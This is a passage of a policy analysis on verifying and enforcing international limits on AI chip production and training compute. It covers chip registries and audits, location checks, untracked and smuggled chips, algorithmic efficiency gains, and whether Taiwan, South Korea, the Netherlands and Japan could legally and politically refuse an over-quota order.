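*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates a registry of owners and locations as highly feasible in less than a year, and a full chain of custody as only moderately feasible in one to three years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls registries "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Ansari also notes that identifying chips by tiny physical differences would be harder to fake than a printed number, but that these methods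 need more work on security.

Belfield proposes random audits of such a registry and rightly argues that they work well against large diversions. Suppose a data centre has registered 10,000 chips and 100 of them are missing. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of finding that at least one is gone. If only 16 are missing, the chance is about 39%, and inspectors would have to look for roughly 1,700 chips to raise it to 95%.

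Location checks could show where a chip is between visits:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore proves that whatever signed the number is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers can narrow the area, but they cannot identify a building.

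Research that Ansari cites estimates that several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years. Ansari rates the software version as near-term, while a version with strong protection against tampering still requires research and development. The weakness is that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could have another device answer from the approved location. The H100 already contains such a key, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes existing chips as probably insecure against the most capable governments and estimates that location checks will take two to four years. The chips may also need an internet connection, which a secret data centre would not provide.

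Control features built into the chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. By then, chip production may no longer be concentrated in so few companies. Inspectors could start counting serial numbers in data centres much sooner, although governments would have to let them in.

### Chips that the records miss

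Production records would start only when an agreement does, so they would not cover the chips already in use. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that the total had passed the computing power of 15 million H100s by January 2026.

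The stock has grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of recent findings, reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the total would be near 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. The uncertainty is large, since most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The figures count delivered chips, some of which may not be running yet.

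Koopmanschap and Barten think that owners could be found for all but about a million of the chips made by late 2025, which would limit any hidden cluster to roughly a million chips. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling that resembles a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

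Existing chips lose value as companies buy better ones. Epoch found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading AI chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained with it. But if a limit kept better chips off the market, companies would have good reason to use the old ones for longer.

Chips made in China are also outside the four governments' reach. Huawei's Ascend processors made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025. TSMC's records would help only with processors that contain the dies it made for Sophgo, and inspectors would need access to Chinese plants to verify the rest. Memory deliveries give a partial view of earlier stockpiling. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). That would be enough for more than a million accelerators with six stacks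 each.

Epoch estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. TSMC's records may well include these chips, but would list them as ordinary sales to Nvidia.

Gaming graphics cards can also train and run AI models, though less efficiently than specialized AI chips. They don't use high-bandwidth memory, so a count of that memory would not include them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave these cards out of their analysis but warn that better methods of training over slow connections could make them more useful. A quota that included them would restrict millions of ordinary buyers.

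Even dedicated AI chips have many uses. Five leading AI developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That was at most two-fifths of the world's stock. Cloud customers and other businesses had much of the rest, and a production quota would limit their supply too.

A foundry's records also cannot show who uses a chip after its sale, or for what. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, so the registered owner is often not the user. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between research and serving customers, and the same chips can switch between the two.

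In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log the purpose and chip-hours of every workload. They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. For Anthropic, which used the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, a 6% error would equal about 71,000 H100s. This might be accurate enough to show that a company had shifted most of its computing power away from research, but it could not rule out a large secret training run.

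### Better algorithms

Better algorithms may weaken a fixed limit faster than the threefold yearly gain cited by Scher and colleagues suggests. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of a December 2025 paper of the same name by Ho and colleagues, reports that training a model of the same capability takes about one-sixth as much computation each year as the year before. The paper puts many AI tests on a single scale, then separates gains due to more computation from gains due to better software.

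At that rate, a fixed limit would permit 6 × 6 = 36 times as much effective computation after two years. A run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ today, and 16 H100s could do the work of 576. To keep the permitted capability constant, governments would have to lower the threshold from 16 H100s to less than half of one, so every AI chip would need monitoring.

The true rate is uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation and estimates efficiency gains of 16–60 times a year, which would be 256–3,600 times over two years. This analysis measures how little computation developers need to catch up with existing models. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, partly because developers can learn from those models.

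Anthropic's recent disclosures strengthen the objection. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said many of the models used far fewer operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). About 32,500 H200s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. Those chips would provide less than 3% of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

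backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers "most" models, so Anthropic's largest could still have used more. The reply is correct, but it doesn't remove the problem, since some of the models below 10²⁶ also advanced the frontier.

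Developing better algorithms also takes computing power, which Kaplan still calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers have to test many ideas to find the few that work, and Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that chips still matter.

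This answer supports a production quota, which would slow the discovery of better algorithms by leaving companies with fewer chips for experiments. It gives much weaker support to a fixed limit on training runs or small clusters, because once someone has found a better method, others can use it on very few chips.

Some developers are therefore considering limits on something other than computing power. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. Kaplan points out that loss misses what models learn in the later stage of reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss would also move verification from the chip industry to the developers,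 where inspectors would have to test the models.

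## Could the four governments refuse an order over an agreed limit?

Taiwan and South Korea could probably use existing laws to block the export of chips made for an order over the agreed limit. They would need a new statute to stop a plant from making the chips. Whether either government would dare to refuse an American customer depends mostly on the United States.

### An invented order

In a hypothetical case, an international agreement gives each chip designer a yearly quota. By September, an American designer that nobody suspects of supplying China has used up its share. It then orders 10,000 more wafers of an H200-class chip from TSMC, and the memory to go with them from SK Hynix. The wafers would take up only about 5% of a month's output from TSMC's 5-nanometre family. They would yield roughly 430,000 accelerators, which would need about 2.6 million memory stacks.

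The table shows what each government would need in order to act at each point, assuming that it has accepted the agreement.

| Point | Taiwan | South Korea | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the order | New statute | New statute | Not involved | Not involved |
| Fabrication | New statute | New statute | Not involved | Not involved |
| Delivery to a domestic packager | New statute | New statute, but most memory goes abroad | Not involved | Not involved |
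| Export | Ministerial notice setting a quota | Ministerial order under a treaty, or a new listing | No chips to stop | Order under an agreement, for memory made in Japan |
| Machines, parts and materials | Mostly a buyer | Mostly a buyer | Existing licences for listed goods | Existing licences for listed goods; order under an agreement for others |

#### Before anything leaves the country

Taiwan's ministry could ask TSMC about the order and might know of it within days, but it has no power to forbid it. TSMC could decline the order voluntarily, but the designer could sue if it had reserved capacity by contract. If SK Hynix and Samsung agreed with each other to refuse to supply the memory, American antitrust law could treat this as an illegal boycott. Both companies pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing memory prices in the United States. A government order would give the companies a much better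 defence than a voluntary refusal.

Taiwan's government also has some informal influence over TSMC, because its National Development Fund owns about 6% of the company and has a seat on the board. But foreign investors own most of TSMC, and its directors would find it hard to refuse a large lawful order just because one shareholder objected.

A law that limits chip production would have precedents in Japan and South Korea. To carry out the Montreal Protocol, Japan passed a law in 1988 that requires manufacturers of ozone-depleting chemicals to get permission for the quantity they produce, and South Korea passed a similar one. A chip law could require a permit for each AI chip design before the foundry makes the masks for it, and let the ministry refuse permission for more wafers once the designer had used up its quota. The legislature would have to pass such a law, and in Taiwan that would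 take opposition votes.

Taiwanese law also does not cover delivery to a packaging company in Taiwan. American law might, because it extends to transfers within a foreign country. But BIS does not ordinarily license goods arriving in the United States, so the American government, even if it were willing, would probably need another law to keep the finished accelerators out of American data centres.

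#### At the border

The best early chance to stop the order is when the memory stacks leave South Korea, which they must do before anyone can package them with TSMC's dies. If Seoul had promulgated the agreement as a treaty, the trade minister could order limits on these exports. Without a treaty, the minister would have to put the memory on the strategic items list and then find a security reason to refuse a licence.

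The designer could turn to Micron, the third supplier. Micron is American, but it has made most of its high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan and Japan, so Taipei and Tokyo could restrict those exports too. Seoul, Taipei and Tokyo would all have to act, and Micron's planned plants in Idaho will make such restrictions less effective.

Taiwan could then stop the finished accelerators with an export quota. It would have time to issue the notice, because fabrication takes about three months and packaging and testing add several weeks. The maximum fine for an unauthorised export would be only about $9 per wafer in this order, so the ministry would have to rely on its power to suspend the company's exports. Refusing at this point would leave many dies in Taiwanese warehouses, and a later government could release them.

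#### Machines, parts and materials

TSMC would not need a new machine to make 10,000 wafers, so the Dutch government could not stop this order by refusing an export licence for one. It could instead threaten to hold back spare parts or future machines until TSMC complied. It has the licensing power to do this, although the EU is responsible for trade policy. The Netherlands would probably want the EU to join any agreement that capped exports to friendly countries.

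Japan may be able to target AI chips more precisely by withholding package substrates, the boards that connect packaged chips to the rest of the computer. Manufacturers make each substrate for a particular chip, and the Japanese company Ibiden supplies many of those for leading AI processors. Japan could withhold one design without affecting Apple's phone chips, which withholding photoresist would also affect. Japan would need a new order requiring licenses for these exports, and the chip's designer could turn to Taiwanese suppliers such as Unimicron unless Taiwan kept their substrates from reaching the packaging plants.

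### Whether trade law would allow it

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main WTO agreement on goods, bans most export restrictions, including quotas and licences, but not export duties or taxes. The ban would clearly cover a Taiwanese quota on AI chip exports. It probably would not cover a limit on production that treated chips for domestic and foreign buyers alike, because the ban concerns exports. The four governments already have the power to restrict exports, but they lack the power to limit production.

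Article I also requires a government to treat all WTO members the same. A quota that cut off American buyers while supplying Japanese ones would therefore be harder to defend than one that applied the same rule to every designer.

There is very little case law on export controls. In 1949 GATT members voted 17 to 1 to reject Czechoslovakia's complaint about American export licensing. China complained about American chip controls in December 2022, but the case has not reached a panel. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) finds it surprisingly hard to say whether the American controls break Articles I and XI, and whether the security exception would excuse them if they did.

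#### The security exception

The exception is Article XXI, which the Jean Monnet Program (2025) reprints in its teaching materials. It lets a government take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests, provided that the action concerns one of three things:

- nuclear materials;
- arms, or other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment;
- a time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

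A separate clause covers action that a government takes to meet its obligations under the United Nations Charter for peace and security.

No panel had ruled on the exception until Ukraine complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods in transit across its territory. Russia argued that only Russia could judge its own security needs. The panel's report, the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), rejected that argument but still found for Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019) calls it the first WTO decision on whether a panel may review such a claim at all. The panel reasoned in four steps:

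1. A panel decides for itself whether there is a war or emergency.
2. An emergency means armed conflict, a latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes do not count.
3. The government may decide what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith. The further the emergency is from war, the more clearly it has to explain those interests.
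4. The measure must have a plausible connection to them.

Russia met this test because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 were close to war.

Taiwan's refusal of the hypothetical order would easily pass the fourth step, since more chips allow more AI training. The second step would be much harder to pass, because a designer exceeding its quota is not an emergency in international relations, and a treaty meant to prevent a crisis would normally take effect before there was one. To claim an emergency, a government might point to a dangerous race between the United States and China, or to a serious AI-enabled attack, though the argument would be much stronger after an attack than before.

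Kim (2025), in a law review article on American chip subsidies, reads the panels as allowing the exception only in war or after a complete break in relations. That seems narrower than the 2019 panel's definition. But in 2022 other panels rejected American claims that steel imports or events in Hong Kong amounted to an emergency that qualified for the exception, so a government should not count on panels to read it broadly.

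The clause on military supplies would cover chips for an army's data centre more easily than chips ordered for commercial use. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* treats chips as a typical hard case, because private companies buy most of them for civilian purposes, while the United States defends its controls by citing military modernisation.

#### Ways around the exception

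A binding UN Security Council resolution would solve most of this through the Charter clause. Either the United States or China could veto it, so it would work only for an agreement both supported. Taiwan is not a UN member and might not be able to claim an obligation under the Charter.

WTO members can also waive the rules by a three-quarters vote. In 2003 they did this for the Kimberley Process, under which governments refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside a certification scheme. A compute agreement that banned sales to non-members would closely resemble the Kimberley Process. Governments could also rely on the general exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health. They would have to show that a less restrictive measure would not work, which would be difficult while experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.

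In practice, WTO law would do little to stop the four governments from refusing. The WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, so a government that loses can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing. The United States would also find it awkward to sue over the hypothetical order, since it has long insisted that panels may not second-guess a security claim. South Korea's free trade agreement with the United States requires a tribunal to accept the security exception once a government invokes it. If Washington objected to a refusal, it would probably use tariffs first.

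### Washington's leverage

If the United States supported the limit, it could hold its own chip designer to the quota, and the four governments would be a backup. Their powers matter most if the United States stops enforcing an agreement or never joins one.

Some of the American threats would make a chip shortage worse. Cutting TSMC off from American machines and software would devastate the company, but it would also cut off most of Nvidia's supply. Banning American parts for ASML would slow the growth of chip production. Washington could use these measures to punish a refusal, but they would not get it the 430,000 accelerators.

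American tariffs on cars or machinery would hurt Japan and South Korea without interrupting the chip supply. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise tariffs on South Korean goods from 15% to 25% because the National Assembly had not yet approved a trade deal. Taiwan faces a similar threat over its own deal. Global Taiwan Institute's *What's In the New US-Taiwan "Agreement on Reciprocal Trade"?* (2026) explains that future American tariffs on Taiwan's chips will depend on how much Taiwanese companies invest in the United States. Under a companion agreement, they are to invest $250 billion there, and Taiwan's government is to guarantee another $250 billion in credit. If TSMC builds more factories in America to avoid tariffs, more of its production will be outside Taipei's control.

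In its November 2026 rule, BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion of its rules with import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips and a lower status in the American export control system. The rule targets evasion by Chinese companies, but all three measures would work just as well against a government that refused to supply an American company.

The United States could also threaten to withhold the AI itself. In June 2026, an American directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. Losing such models would quickly disrupt a country whose hospitals, banks and army relied on them.

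The United States' strongest leverage over the four governments is probably their reliance on it for defence. It has about 28,500 troops in South Korea and more than 50,000 in Japan, and it leads NATO, which defends the Netherlands. Taiwan has no defence treaty and depends on American arms and the hope that American forces would come to its aid. Officials in Taipei would consider the risk of losing that help even if no president threatened to withdraw it.

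### Production outside the four governments' reach

TSMC could try to fill the hypothetical order in Arizona. When it announced the project in 2020, it planned a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month for the first plant, so 10,000 wafers would be about two weeks' output. Taiwanese and Korean export licences do not cover output from TSMC's Arizona site, Samsung's plant in Texas or Intel's American plants.

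The rest of the supply chain has moved more slowly. TSMC has sent Arizona dies back to Taiwan for advanced packaging, and Amkor does not expect to begin production at its large Arizona packaging plant until about 2028. The chips would still need memory from South Korea, or from Micron's plants in Taiwan and Japan. For now the four governments could probably stop an American-made die from becoming a finished accelerator. Stopping it will become harder once packaging and memory plants open in the United States, so an agreement reached in 2030 would give them less power than one reached in 2027.

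### The case for acting without Washington

Several writers have proposed that middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China, should use such advantages together. The most developed plan, in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, is a binding agreement that would take effect without either superpower. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.

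Penalties would become harsher as an outsider pursued more dangerous research, from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases members could claim a right to self-defence. They would publish the red lines in advance so that an outsider could predict the response, and act together so that it could not easily single out one member for retaliation. As the coalition grew, countries would lose more by staying outside. Eventually one superpower might join to put pressure on the other.

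The plan would start once its members had 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. The four chipmaking countries have about 7% of output and less than 3% of population. Adding the rest of the EU would bring output to nearly a quarter but population to only about 8%, so the coalition would also need India or several other populous countries. The additional members would give it legitimacy and bigger markets, but they would add little control over chips and make negotiations longer.

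MIRI similarly argues that an agreement can work without every country joining if its members control advanced chips, chip plants and cloud access. The four governments could control much of the supply of chips and many of the plants, but American companies run the biggest clouds.

In *How can the middle powers avoid getting...*, the research group Forethought suggests a tougher bargain, in which countries such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would keep supplying American AI companies in return for guaranteed access to those companies' best models. If the United States refused, these countries would threaten to sell chips and equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments now consider acceptable. The bargain could win better terms for the middle powers, but it would be hard to combine with a compute limit, since carrying out the threat would send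 more chips to China. Forethought does list pressure for a pause among the possible benefits of stronger middle powers.

### The case that they could not

The American government has already tested its influence over ASML, the most powerful company on this list. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* argues that Washington does not control ASML, the most important lever. Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the negotiations of 2022–24 and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Challenges to Chokepoints*.

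The Dutch seemed to win some concessions. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, and ASML kept shipping immersion machines to China for months after the two governments reached a deal in January 2023. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% to 29% that year. But the interviews suggest that Washington would have imposed its own controls anyway, and that both sides had agreed the timetable in advance. One official described the FDPR as a "pistol on the table" throughout the talks. The Dutch government partially revoked ASML's licences soon after American officials learned how many machines the company was shipping.

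The former American officials whom Dylan interviewed held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and several later wished they had pushed harder. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delay. The Trump administration has shown less restraint.

Dylan concludes that a middle power needs three things: an asset the leading power cannot easily replace, less to lose than the leading power if supply stops, and the ability to withstand escalation. The four governments together meet the first condition better than the Netherlands did alone, because the United States could not quickly replace TSMC, South Korea's memory chipmakers, ASML and Tokyo Electron all at once.

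They would struggle with the other two. A halt in AI chip supplies would badly damage American technology companies, but AI hardware makes up a far larger part of Taiwan's economy than of America's. Washington could also deal with each government separately, for example by offering South Korea lower tariffs to resume memory shipments and warning Taiwan about arms sales. Once South Korea gave in, Japan would have less reason to hold out. The middle-power plan proposes sharing the costs of retaliation, but money cannot replace an American security guarantee.

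Dylan's evidence has limits. The Dutch were resisting a US request to restrict sales to China, and they cared about those sales mostly for commercial reasons. A government that believed a limit was necessary for its survival might accept much greater losses. The United States would also be asking for sales rather than restrictions, and its export law cannot compel ASML to ship a machine.

The four governments could probably delay an American order for weeks or months, but not enforce a lasting limit against determined American opposition. Their chances would be much better if Washington were indifferent, or divided between the president and Congress. They would also have to refuse China on the same terms, or no American government would tolerate the limit.

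### Whether Pax Silica could be the forum

Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates policy on AI supply chains. Japan and South Korea were among its seven founders in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), and its declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026. The Netherlands signed in June 2026 (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI*, 2026), and the EU signed a day later (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Taiwan had been invited but had not signed by the middle of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*.

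Some of the initiative's work could be useful for a compute limit. The declaration, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published, calls for cooperation in enforcing policies that protect sensitive technologies. Members are also planning a "Pax Pass" for valuable AI goods that travel through Panama, with advance approval and cargo verification (The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026)). The pass is meant to speed up trade, but its shipping records could also help count accelerators. The San Francisco Declaration is part of the initiative too, and its working groups could agree on common product definitions or on how customs services share data.

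However, the group exists to secure and expand the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI, not to limit it. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as a non-binding statement of intent with no new chip policies. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, has said that members must be "fundamentally aligned with the United States" on broader geopolitical issues (Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*). A member that proposed refusing American orders would hardly meet that condition. The group was also meant to do without China, whose participation a global limit would need.

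If Washington came to support a limit, Pax Silica would be a convenient place to organise the suppliers, alongside a separate negotiation with Beijing. Without American support, the four governments would do better to meet on their own. They could start with a modest step that Washington might tolerate, such as a shared count of AI chips, memory and machines. Taiwan could take part through its trade offices without signing a treaty.
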